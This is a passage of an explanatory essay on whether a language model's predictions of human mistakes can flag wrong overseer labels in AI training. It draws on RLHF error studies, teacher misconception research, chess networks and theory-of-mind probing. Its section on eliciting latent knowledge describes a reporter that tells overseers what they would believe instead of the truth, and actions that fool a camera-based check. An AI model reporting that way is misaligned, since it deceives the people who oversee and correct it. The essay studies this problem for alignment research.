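# Using a Language Model's Predictions of Human Mistakes to Find Where It Knows Better Than the People Who Check It

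## The problem of a model that may know more than its overseers

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn it into an assistant and test it largely by asking people to grade its answers. A person whose judgments are used to train or check a model is an overseer, and the overseer's answer or rating for an item is the item's label. Overseers make mistakes, and a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing may be able to predict them. This suggests a way to find wrong labels without already having a set of correct ones. Developers could compare the model's prediction of what people will answer with the answer the model itself treats as true, then recheck the items where the two differ. Whether this can work depends on how predicting a mistake relates to knowing the right answer.

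### How people's judgments enter training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first train a language model further on chosen prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier version. A mistake the reward model has learned from the raters therefore also affects responses that no rater ever saw.

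Developers accept this arrangement because they have no formula for a good answer, which is why Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy signal. People also supply the answer keys for tests. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, used annotators to judge long, free-form responses because no ground truth existed for them. If an annotator gets such an item wrong, a model that gets it right is marked wrong.

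Wrong labels are common enough to matter. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels in two preference datasets wherever a model's scores disagreed with them, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. For each dataset, it then trained one model on the original labels and another on the altered set, and compared both with the same starting model. Reversal raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The second gain is small, but reversal probably corrected more labels than it spoiled, though the results don't show that every reversed label was wrong.

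### Slips and systematic errors

The usual remedy for bad labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. This corrects random slips, such as when a rater knows the answer but clicks the wrong box, but it doesn't correct systematic errors, which many people make in the same direction. Suppose each rater slips independently 10% of the time on a question with two options. A majority of three raters is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of nine less than 0.1% of the time. If instead 70% of people hold the same false belief about the question, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, from 78% of the time with three raters to 90% with nine.

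Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that independent errors in RLHF data average out if they are centred on the true preference, but shifts in one direction do not. They hypothesize that stress among raters causes such shifts, though they have not measured this. A false belief shared by raters would have the same statistical effect.

Training itself also removes slips. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.804 on a standard test after their makers had randomised a quarter of the training labels, and 0.757 with half of them randomised, where guessing would score about 0.5. (The same experiments found little harm from a "systematic shift" in the labels, but that was an error of calibration, and nobody's belief about which answer was better had changed.)

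Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the two kinds of error directly. Their project at OpenAI used weak models as stand-ins for human overseers and trained stronger models on the labels they produced. For this comparison they wanted a student able to reproduce every mistake of its supervisor, and they built both out of probes. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, and a probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as true or false, from activations. The team took one model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions, and gave the supervisor only some of the numbers and the student all of them. Three versions of the experiment followed:

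- With the supervisor's real labels, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. It agreed with the labels more often than the labels were correct, a sign that it had learned the errors too.
- With the same number of errors scattered at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- With random errors added to a supervisor's real ones, the student ended close to the accuracy that the supervisor had before the addition. Training had removed the noise and little else.

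The team then made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt. They took the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the student closed when trained on the supervisor's verdicts. The student ordinarily closed about 20% of the gap, but only 0.2% when the prompt included the verdict. Burns and colleagues expect highly capable models to be very good at imitating human supervisors, which would make real training more like the case with the verdict in the prompt. However, the supervisors in these experiments were models or artificial rules, so the results do not show how people's errors are distributed.

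*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) treats the problem mathematically for linear learners, a simple class, judged by squared error. Such a learner inherits the supervisors' errors that it can represent and may filter out the others. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the learner's own error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference is due entirely to whether the learner can represent the supervisors' large errors. A language model can probably represent a popular misconception, since people have written it down many times.

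In *CleanRM* (2026), each item has its own probability that the recorded feedback is the reverse of the true preference. Where that probability is high, the wrong feedback dominates the training updates, and the reward model memorises it. An average error rate for the whole dataset can hide such items.

Automated checkers offer a parallel to human overseers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random faults mostly delayed learning, while checkers that consistently accepted some kind of wrong answer could stall learning or ruin the model's performance. But checkers that consistently rejected some kind of right answer did about as little lasting harm as random faults, because the model could learn to avoid the form that triggered the rejection. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi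 (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, although random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. A false belief among overseers is the damaging kind of error because it leads them to accept a wrong answer.

### Three answers to one question

Many people mistakenly think summer is warmer than winter because the Earth is closer to the Sun. In 1987 the filmmakers Matthew Schneps and Philip Sadler asked 23 Harvard graduates, faculty members and alumni to explain the difference. Creators' *Summer Has Returned. ... But Why?* reports that 21 of them did not know, and that the reason they gave most often was distance from the Sun. These 23 people were not a survey sample, but science teachers know the mistake well, and GBH's *the importance of getting things wrong* (2016) reports it among both children and adults.

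The tilt of the Earth's axis, about 23.4 degrees, causes the seasons by turning each hemisphere towards the Sun for part of the year. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only 1.67%, according to HyperPhysics, a university reference site, and the Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter. If distance were the cause, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time, as Science-Education-Research's *summer occurs when the Earth is nearest the Sun* points out.

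Suppose an overseer has to mark one of two explanations, distance or tilt, as correct. Three quantities then need to be kept apart.

The label is what this overseer actually marked, say "distance". It is a record of one event.

The predicted human answer is what the model expects people to mark. It is most useful as a probability for each option, because people differ. For example, the model might predict that 70% of people will mark distance and 30% will mark tilt (invented figures). A good prediction matches what people mark, even when they are wrong.

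The model's own answer is the one it treats as true, here "tilt". Researchers can take it from the model's output or try to read it from the activations with a probe. The two sources may disagree, for instance when the output shifts towards the opinion of the person asking. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a study of models trained to give wrong answers on cue, found that probes could usually recover what a model knew regardless of its output.

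The same question can turn out in several ways:

| Situation | Label | Predicted human answer | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer makes the common mistake | distance | mostly distance | tilt |
| The overseer knows some astronomy | tilt | mostly distance | tilt |
| The model makes the common mistake too | distance | mostly distance | distance |

The first two rows have the same gap between the predicted human answer and the model's own answer, but of their two labels, only the first is wrong. The third row shows a shared error, a mistake that both the model and the overseers make. That row has no gap, so the comparison gives no reason to check the label.

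### Reporting the truth or reporting what people believe

The seasons are an easy case because anyone can look up the answer. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on cases where nobody can look it up. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, meaning the information its internal state contains, whether or not its answers express it.

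The running example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions. People look at the forecast and judge whether the outcome is good. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the forecast would still look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast that picture correctly. The paper therefore proposes adding a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

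Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions. The two give the same answers when people are right and differ only when people are fooled. If the diamond has gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. Training on human answers doesn't reward the direct translator over the human simulator, so which one emerges depends on what kind of solution the training process happens to favour.

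Imperfect labels give the human simulator an advantage, which can be calculated for questions with two possible answers. Suppose overseers share a mistake on a fraction *e* of the items and also slip at random on a fraction *s* of all items. The human simulator reproduces the shared mistakes but cannot predict the slips, so it disagrees with the labels at rate *s*. The direct translator disagrees at rate *s* + *e*(1 − 2*s*). With shared mistakes on 2% of items and slips on 10%, the rates are 10% and 11.6%. Shared mistakes count only against the direct translator, while slips count against both reporters and slightly shrink the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues accordingly write that avoiding this advantage requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains in everyday terms that once a list of supposedly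 true answers contains a false one, the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the list and the rule "tell the truth" does not.

Christiano and colleagues think a human simulator could emerge even from perfect labels, so they do not regard bad labels as the deepest part of the problem. They also think training could tolerate a few errors if it already favored honesty. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to produce an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. One of their suggestions for reducing errors is to have an AI critic point out how a human judgment might be wrong. They expect this to be relatively easy for a system that can predict both human judgments and the truth.

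### Two claims

That suggestion is close to the proposal to use predicted mistakes to find wrong labels, but the suggestion assumes that the system can predict the truth. The proposal has two parts that need separate evidence.

The first claim is that if a model can predict which wrong answer people will give, it is more likely to know the right one. The diamond example supports this less than it may seem to. In that example, the predictor forecasts a camera image that the tampering produces, so it has to represent the tampering. The Earth's tilt does not produce people's wrong answer about the seasons, so a model might predict "distance" just because people often write it.

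The second claim is that the gap between the model's own answer and the answer it predicts a human would give can be used to find wrong labels. This holds if labels with a large gap are wrong more often than other labels, by enough to justify the effort of reviewing them.

Either claim could be true without the other. Ordinary tests might show that a model's own answers are good, and the gap might be useful, even if skill at predicting mistakes revealed nothing about knowledge. Or that skill might be a sign of knowledge, but the gap might mainly pick out questions that the overseers had answered correctly because they were better informed than most people. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure from prediction to corrected label, so the evidence for each claim has to come from work on the separate steps.

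## Does predicting a wrong answer show knowledge of the right one?

An experienced astronomy teacher can predict that many pupils will blame the seasons on Earth's distance from the Sun. The teacher knows the right explanation and has heard the wrong one every year. A model can make the same prediction in other ways, some of which require no knowledge of astronomy. If models predicted human mistakes the way the teacher does, each correct prediction would be a good sign that the model also knew the right answer.

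### Three ways to predict a mistake

A teacher predicts a wrong answer by knowing both the truth and how the popular belief departs from it. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) collects 101 faulty mathematical rules that researchers had documented among school students. A student who thinks that √(a² + b²) equals a + b will calculate √(8² + 3²) as 11, when it is about 8.54. Anyone who understands both the correct procedure and the faulty rule can predict the 11 and know that it is wrong.

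A model can also predict a mistake because it makes the same mistake itself. If its own answer is that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, and it predicts that most people will give the same answer, it will be right about the people. Language models share many human mistakes. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models of different sizes 3,202 multiple-choice questions and compared their errors with students' recorded answers. When the smallest model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 51% of the time, and for larger models the figure reached 59%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

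The model may instead be recalling what people often write, such as the distance explanation, without having a settled view of its own. Recall can also produce wrong answers to new questions, because a model can memorize a faulty rule as easily as a faulty answer. The software in *MalruleLib* keeps the correct and faulty procedures in separate programs, and the faulty program produces the 11 without using the correct one.

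Only the teacher's way of predicting a mistake implies knowledge of the right answer. A model that recalls a famous misconception probably also knows the right answer, since a text that mentions the misconception usually corrects it in the next sentence. Mistakes that nobody has written about come with no such correction, and they are also the most likely to go unnoticed in a set of labels.

Knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee that a model can predict the mistake either. The nine models in *MalruleLib* solved 66% of the problems but predicted only 40% of the misconception-driven answers. In Yeltekin's *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), some of the coding models asked to answer as a confused student often gave the correct answer instead.

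Predicting what people will answer is also different from predicting that they will be wrong. A forecast that 70% of people will mark "distance" and 30% "tilt" as the cause of the seasons doesn't specify which answer is correct. It becomes a forecast of error only when someone adds that the answer is tilt. So when nobody is sure of the correct answer, developers can confirm that people answered as the model predicted, but not that they were mistaken.

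Predicting an error doesn't require knowing the right answer. Most of us could predict that a roomful of strangers would do badly on a Hungarian grammar test that we would fail ourselves, because we only need to recognise that the questions are hard.

A model's overall score for predicting people's answers mixes these abilities. In the data of Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, students chose the right option 60.5% of the time on average. A model that always predicted the right option would therefore match about 60% of the students' answers without predicting a single mistake. Evidence for the link between prediction and knowledge has to come from the items that people get wrong.

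### What science teachers knew

Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from people. Philip Sadler, one of the two filmmakers who had questioned the Harvard graduates about the seasons, later tested science teachers on both the right answers and their students' wrong ones. He, Gerhard Sonnert and three co-authors published the study of 181 American middle school physical science teachers and 9,556 of their students as *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (2013). Sadler and Sonnert's *Understanding Misconceptions* (2016), an article for the American Federation of Teachers, gives a shorter account and breaks down the teachers' responses.

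Teachers and students answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the teachers also named the wrong answer they thought students were most likely to choose. Twelve questions had what Sadler and Sonnert call a strong misconception, meaning that at least half the students who answered wrongly chose the same wrong option. One sample question describes a candle that has burned away completely and asks what became of the wax. The correct answer, that the wax had turned into invisible gases, was chosen by 17% of students. Another 59%, or 71% of those who were wrong, chose the option that it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

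On the 12 questions with strong misconceptions, the teachers' responses divided as follows:

| | Named the students' commonest wrong answer | Did not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answer was right | 40.7% | 41.8% | 82.5% |
| Teacher's own answer was wrong | 2.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 42.7% | 57.3% | 100% |

Overall, a teacher has an 82.5% chance of knowing the answer to one of these questions. Teachers made a correct prediction in 42.7% of responses, and in 40.7% of responses they both made a correct prediction and knew the answer. Given a correct prediction, the chance that the teacher knows the answer is therefore 40.7/42.7, or 95.3%.

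The strength of this evidence is easier to apply to other cases when expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Teachers who knew the right answer named the students' mistake 49.3% of the time (40.7/82.5), compared with 11.4% (2.0/17.5) for teachers who did not know it, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.3. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Here the odds that a teacher knows the answer start at 82.5 to 17.5, or about 4.7 to 1, and a correct prediction of the mistake raises them to about 20 to 1, which is again a probability of 95.3%.

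The 95.3% is high largely because these teachers knew most of the answers anyway. In a harder subject, the person or model making the prediction might know only 30% of the answers. The odds would then start at 3 to 7, and a ratio of 4.3 would raise them to about 1.85 to 1. That is a 65% probability of knowing the answer, so more than a third of the correct predictions would come from predictors that didn't know it. Developers would want this sort of help mainly with hard questions, where a model's chance of knowing the answer may well be low.

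A failed prediction is weak evidence that the predictor doesn't know the right answer. Teachers who named the wrong mistake, or otherwise failed to predict it, still knew the right answer 73% of the time (41.8/57.3).

Sadler and Sonnert conclude that knowing the subject is "necessary, but not sufficient" for knowing the students' misconceptions. They also remark that the 2.0% group is too small to interpret easily. With 181 teachers and 12 questions, it amounts to roughly 43 responses, and the likelihood ratio depends heavily on that number.

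### How the wording of the question creates the link

The teachers had to predict the students' most common *wrong* answer. A teacher who believed that the wax had dripped to the bottom of the holder marked that option as correct, and so could hardly name it as a mistake. Such a teacher would pick another option and get no credit for predicting the students, even if he or she expected most of them to choose the dripping wax. Sadler and Sonnert report that most teachers who answered wrongly had chosen the dominant misconception, so most of them were in this position.

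The wording therefore lowers the number of correct predictions among teachers who did not know the answer, and this inflates the likelihood ratio. A fairer comparison would leave out the teachers who held the misconception, and ask how often the remaining wrong teachers named it. Sadler and Sonnert do not give the exact share who held it, but the calculation is possible for a range of assumed shares:

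| Assumed share of wrong responses that were the misconception | Wrong responses left that could name it | Share of those that did name it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% of all responses | 23% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 7.0% | 29% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 5.3% | 38% | 1.3 |
| 77% | 4.0% | 50% | 1.0 |

Since "most" means more than half, the ratio in this comparison is below about 2.2. Even a ratio of 2.2 would raise a starting probability of 30% to only 48%. If 77% of the wrong responses were the misconception, teachers with some other wrong idea predicted their students just as well as teachers who knew the science, and a correct prediction showed only that the teacher did not share the misconception. A share of 77% is plausible, since 71% of the students who were wrong about the candle chose the same option.

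A different question could even have reversed the result. Suppose the researchers had asked which option students would choose most often, right or wrong. On a question like the one about the candle, a teacher who held the misconception would probably have named it, believing that most students would get the question right. If half of the wrong responses were of this kind, teachers who did not know the answer would have predicted the students correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 49% for teachers who did know it. A correct prediction would then have been slight evidence that a teacher did not know the answer.

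*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* (2020), a later study with the same design, shows the same pattern. Chen, Sonnert, Sadler and Sunbury tested fewer than 80 high school biology teachers and their 2,749 students on 29 questions. They counted each student's answer to each question as one case and classified it by what the teacher knew. In 46.7% of cases the teacher knew both the right answer and the most common wrong one, in 46.4% only the right answer, in 6% neither, and in 0.9% only the wrong one. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 3.8.

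The researchers call the 0.9% "a bizarre combination" because the teacher must have chosen an unusual wrong answer instead of either the right answer or the misconception. This is again an effect of the wording. They then excluded these cases from their analysis, which was reasonable for a study of how much students learn, but the rest of the paper therefore provides no evidence about predictors who lack the right answer. The 3.8 is also rough. The same paper reports that teachers identified the misconception on 31% of the questions on average and that no teacher exceeded 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.6% of cases in which a teacher identified it.

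Both studies are also hard to apply to a model because their percentages combine differences between teachers with differences between questions. Conscientious teachers may be better both at answering questions and at predicting mistakes, which would produce a link even if, for any single teacher, predicting the mistake on a question were unrelated to knowing its answer. Developers usually work with one model at a time and need to know whether it is right more often on the items where it predicts the human mistake. Sadler and Sonnert do at least find that teachers' knowledge varied by topic. A good grasp of electrical circuits and the misconceptions about them, for example, had little to do with teaching chemical reactions well.

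Developers who ask a model "which wrong answer will people pick?" create the same link between its prediction and its own answer. If the model's own answer is that distance causes the seasons, it will treat "distance" as correct and name something else as the popular mistake. The developers will then score its prediction as a failure, although it might have predicted the labels perfectly if they had worded the question differently. Its successes will come almost entirely from items where it doesn't share the popular mistake. Those successes show that the model's answers differ from people's, but the developers could have learned that by asking the model for its own answer.

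Some tests even give the model the correct answer. In one task of *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a test of how well language models understand students, the model receives a question, its correct answer and the wrong options, and must pick the wrong option that students choose most often. For ½ + ⅓, it is told that 5/6 is correct and should pick 2/5, which comes from adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A correct choice suggests that the model recognises this mistake, but it doesn't show that the model would have found 5/6, because the prompt contained it.

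A cleaner test would have the model predict what share of people will choose each option, without marking any option as wrong, and would get the model's own answer separately. A model that made the same mistake as people could then still predict it correctly. If good predictions still tended to go with right answers, the wording of the question would not be the reason.

### A chess network that predicts blunders

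Chess lets us distinguish predicting a person's move from knowing the best one, because computer programs play far better than any person and can serve as the standard of truth. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a neural network that predicts a person's next move from the current position and the previous six moves by each player. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength on the website Lichess. The weakest group had ratings around 1100 and the strongest around 1900, while the average on the site was 1525.

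At its best, each version of Maia predicted the human player's exact move between 51% and 53% of the time. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, chose the same move as the player in 33–41% of positions, depending on how far ahead the team let it look. Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at most. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that Maia also predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured.

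Ordinary chess programs find good moves by searching through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Maia, which predicts human moves, does not search. Adding a small amount of search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Search can show that a tempting move is bad, but the human player had often not checked where it led.

Search does not always lower accuracy. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares several later systems, including Allie, whose accuracy rose from 55.7% to 55.9% with an adaptive form of search. But the paper's own network, Maia-3, reached 57.1% without search, the best result so far.

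As a player, Maia is somewhat better than the people it learned from. Anderson and colleagues compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia Chess, the project's software page, likewise explains that each version makes the average move of players at its rating. As with majority voting, the systematic errors remain. Maia is still nowhere near the engines. Its preferred move agreed with that of the strongest Stockfish setting in the study in 42% of positions for the 1100 version and 46% for the 1900 version. (Some disagreements are harmless, since a position can have several good moves.)

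Anyone who uses Maia to play chess treats its prediction of the human move as its own answer, so the gap between the two is always zero. Maia can predict a blunder without producing a better move, which shows that predicting a mistake doesn't always require knowing the right answer.

The team had to build a second network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, and they used Stockfish to label the moves. They converted Stockfish's evaluation of a position into a probability of winning, using the results of real games with similar evaluations. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% of the time when it also had information that included the players' ratings, the time left on their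 clocks and Stockfish's score for the position.

The team also tried the move-predicting networks on this task, but the specialised ones did far better. The engine had identified which moves were mistakes. The blunder network predicts a blunder without naming a better move, much like someone who can tell that an exam is hard but can't answer the questions.

The counterexample has limits, because a network that predicts chess players does learn something about chess. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network to imitate players of every level and probed its activations for chess concepts. Its representation of a position's quality changed with the level of player it was imitating. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original set of separate Maia versions.

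Language models are more like Maia-2 than like the 1100 version of Maia, because they learn from textbooks and expert discussions as well as from people who are confused. If a model can predict both beginners and experts, the difference between the two predictions gives it some information about the truth, provided the experts are right. So a language model that predicts a common mistake may be more likely than that version of Maia to know the right answer, but that would be because it has also learned from people who knew it.

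### Training language models to make mistakes

Another approach is to teach a language model human mistakes and test whether it can still solve the problems. Earlier research gave reason to expect that it could not, because training on dialogues with students had made models less factually accurate and worse at reasoning. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect under controlled conditions with three small models.

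They wrote a program that generates 16 types of linear equation, each with a correct worked solution and others that contain a documented mistake. One such mistake is multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that b(cx + d) becomes bcx + d instead of bcx + bd. Before introducing any mistakes, they trained each model on 2,000 correct solutions per type, until it solved at least 90% of the equations.

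In the first set of experiments, each model learned a single misconception from between 100 and 3,200 faulty solutions. As the models got better at reproducing the mistake, they got worse at solving equations. Their accuracy fell even on types of equation where the mistake could not arise, because they applied the faulty rule too widely. Adding correct solutions to the training data restored most of the lost accuracy, often with only a quarter as many correct examples as faulty ones, and the models still reproduced the misconception in 90–95% of cases.

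That repair does not show that the models still knew how to solve the equations affected by the misconception. The team wanted to simulate a student who makes one consistent mistake, so it required correct answers only on the other types of equation. Such a model predicts the student's wrong answer very well because it makes the same mistake.

The results were different when the models learned ten misconceptions together. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models got steadily better at reproducing the mistakes, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. This accuracy figure covers all types of equation, including those where the mistakes apply, and the team had not yet added any correct solutions. The same model could therefore produce both the mistaken answer and the right one.

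Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing many different mistakes helps a model tell right reasoning from wrong. The models may instead have benefited from extra practice in algebra, since a faulty solution usually contains several correct steps around the bad one, and they trained on ten sets of such solutions. Either way, the models already knew how to solve the equations when this training began. The experiment shows that a model can keep such knowledge while learning to make mistakes, but it is only weak evidence that learning the mistakes creates the knowledge.

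The models trained on one mistake and the models trained on ten could both reproduce a particular student's wrong answer, so telling them apart required a separate test of whether they could solve the equations correctly. The equations and mistakes were also artificial, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary language model, trained on a mixture of human writing, ends up like one kind or the other.

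When the team removed the worked steps from the training data and kept only the wrong final answers, none of the models learned the misconceptions. Each model reproduced them less than 30% of the time, however many examples it saw, and the models trained on ten mistakes at once also became worse at solving equations correctly. Overseers' labels often leave out the reasoning too. If the same holds outside algebra, a model is more likely to learn why people go wrong from explanations it has read elsewhere than from the labels.

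## Can models represent a belief they do not share?

Comparing a model's own answer with the answer it predicts people will give works only if the model can keep the two separate. If it wrongly predicts that people will share its answer, or adopts a popular mistake as its own answer, the two answers match and the wrong label appears correct. Psychologists study the same ability in people as part of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, want and believe.

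### The false-belief task

A false-belief task tests whether someone can say what a character believes when the character is mistaken. Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) gives this version. Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. Where is the sandwich, and where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answers are "under the couch" and "on the table". Someone who can't separate Sally's belief from the facts will probably say "under the couch" both times.

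In an early study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. But Ullman had already shown in 2023 that models which passed the standard stories could fail after small changes, such as a different material for one of the objects. (A clear bag, for instance, lets a character see the popcorn inside, whatever its label says.)

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for stories that a model gets wrong. Their program builds a story from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, passing on news in private or watching in secret. It tracks who knows what, so it can work out the right answers without a language model. It then extends the stories that the model under test gets wrong. On the hardest type of story for each model, GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions about a character's beliefs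 correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. The questions were sound, since people who checked 100 of them agreed with the program's answer 99% of the time.

Those low scores show that such stories exist, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would meet one. Even in a random sample of questions from all the stories built to defeat it, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time. It did worse on questions that every character would answer the same way (37% correct) than on questions where the characters' answers differed (58%), so it was often losing track of events rather than misjudging beliefs. This matters less for predicting labels, because a model doesn't need to track anyone's movements to predict how an overseer will mark an explanation of the seasons.

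Newer models do better. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested 28 models in a text game where they had to act on a teammate's belief instead of describing it. The teammate had to name the contents of a container. The model could tell the teammate what was inside and lose half a point, or pass and lose nothing. Telling was worth the lost half point only if the teammate was wrong. When models had to choose without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched the ten human players at judging what others believed. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect.

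Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding events that changed nobody's beliefs and by adding changes in who believed what. For models that answered without written reasoning, the extra events had little consistent effect, but the extra belief changes made the successful models less accurate. This suggests that those models were tracking the characters' beliefs and not reacting to the length of the story. However, no model without written reasoning was much better than chance at identifying that it should ask when its own character had left the room and might have missed something.

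### What a correct answer shows

Researchers disagree about what these scores measure. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to whether "having" a theory of mind means giving the answers that people give or reaching them by the same kind of computation. Both sides could be right, because most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories, which researchers use to argue that the computation is different.

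They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Reaching for its own forehead is supposed to show that it recognises itself. But an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass. A language model might similarly pass a false-belief task by following a rule that has little to do with beliefs, especially if developers have trained it on similar items. However, Hu and colleagues also warn that altered stories can test general reasoning more than theory of mind, which is consistent with GPT-4o's trouble with plain events.

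Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, replaced stories with repeated games. In one, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-5 did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. These results are good evidence that a model can use its expectations about someone else. But the model had to predict an opponent's next move, and the Maia chess networks can predict moves without any separate view of which move is best.

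To find wrong labels, a model only has to work out both the correct answer and the answer an overseer would give, on items unlike those in the tests. It doesn't have to think about overseers the way a person would. How it reaches those answers still matters, because a rule fitted to familiar stories would not help with an unfamiliar mistake. Since 2024, several teams have therefore studied what happens inside models as they read such stories.

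### Two beliefs in the activations

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement to the end of the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and ran the text through Mistral-7B, a small open model. When Noor misses the swap, this statement is true but she doesn't believe it.

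They then trained two probes on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. One probe was trained to read whether the statement was true in the story, and the other whether Noor believed it. The truth probes were accurate on many heads. The belief probes did no better than guessing on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers. Further probes could read both truth and belief from some individual heads, so both were present at the same time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar heads in models that process video.

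A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answers. They shifted the activations in the direction that the probes associated with "the character believes this, and it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories with a mistaken character and fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the character was right. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on mistaken characters rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both the mistaken-character and correct-character versions rose only from 37% to 38%. The shift seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to call characters mistaken without making it better at telling which ones were.

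Before the push, Mistral misjudged what two-thirds of the mistaken characters believed, although its activations held usable information about such characters' beliefs. A model may therefore predict what people think less accurately than its internal information would allow, just as it may give worse answers than its knowledge would allow.

### How a model looks up a belief

The probes show that a belief is present but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked this out for short stories about two characters, mainly in Llama-3-70B. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. The model proceeds roughly as follows:

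1. While reading, it gives each character, container and drink a marker for its place in the order, first or second. Where a drink appears, it also stores copies of the markers of the character and container that go with it.
2. At the question, it makes fresh copies of the markers for Carla and her container. Attention matches them to the stored copies and brings back the drink's marker, "second".
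3. It uses that marker to find the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

The team calls this a lookback because the model returns to the earlier text only when it needs information from it. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, another marker lets the model retrieve her action and add it to Bob's beliefs.

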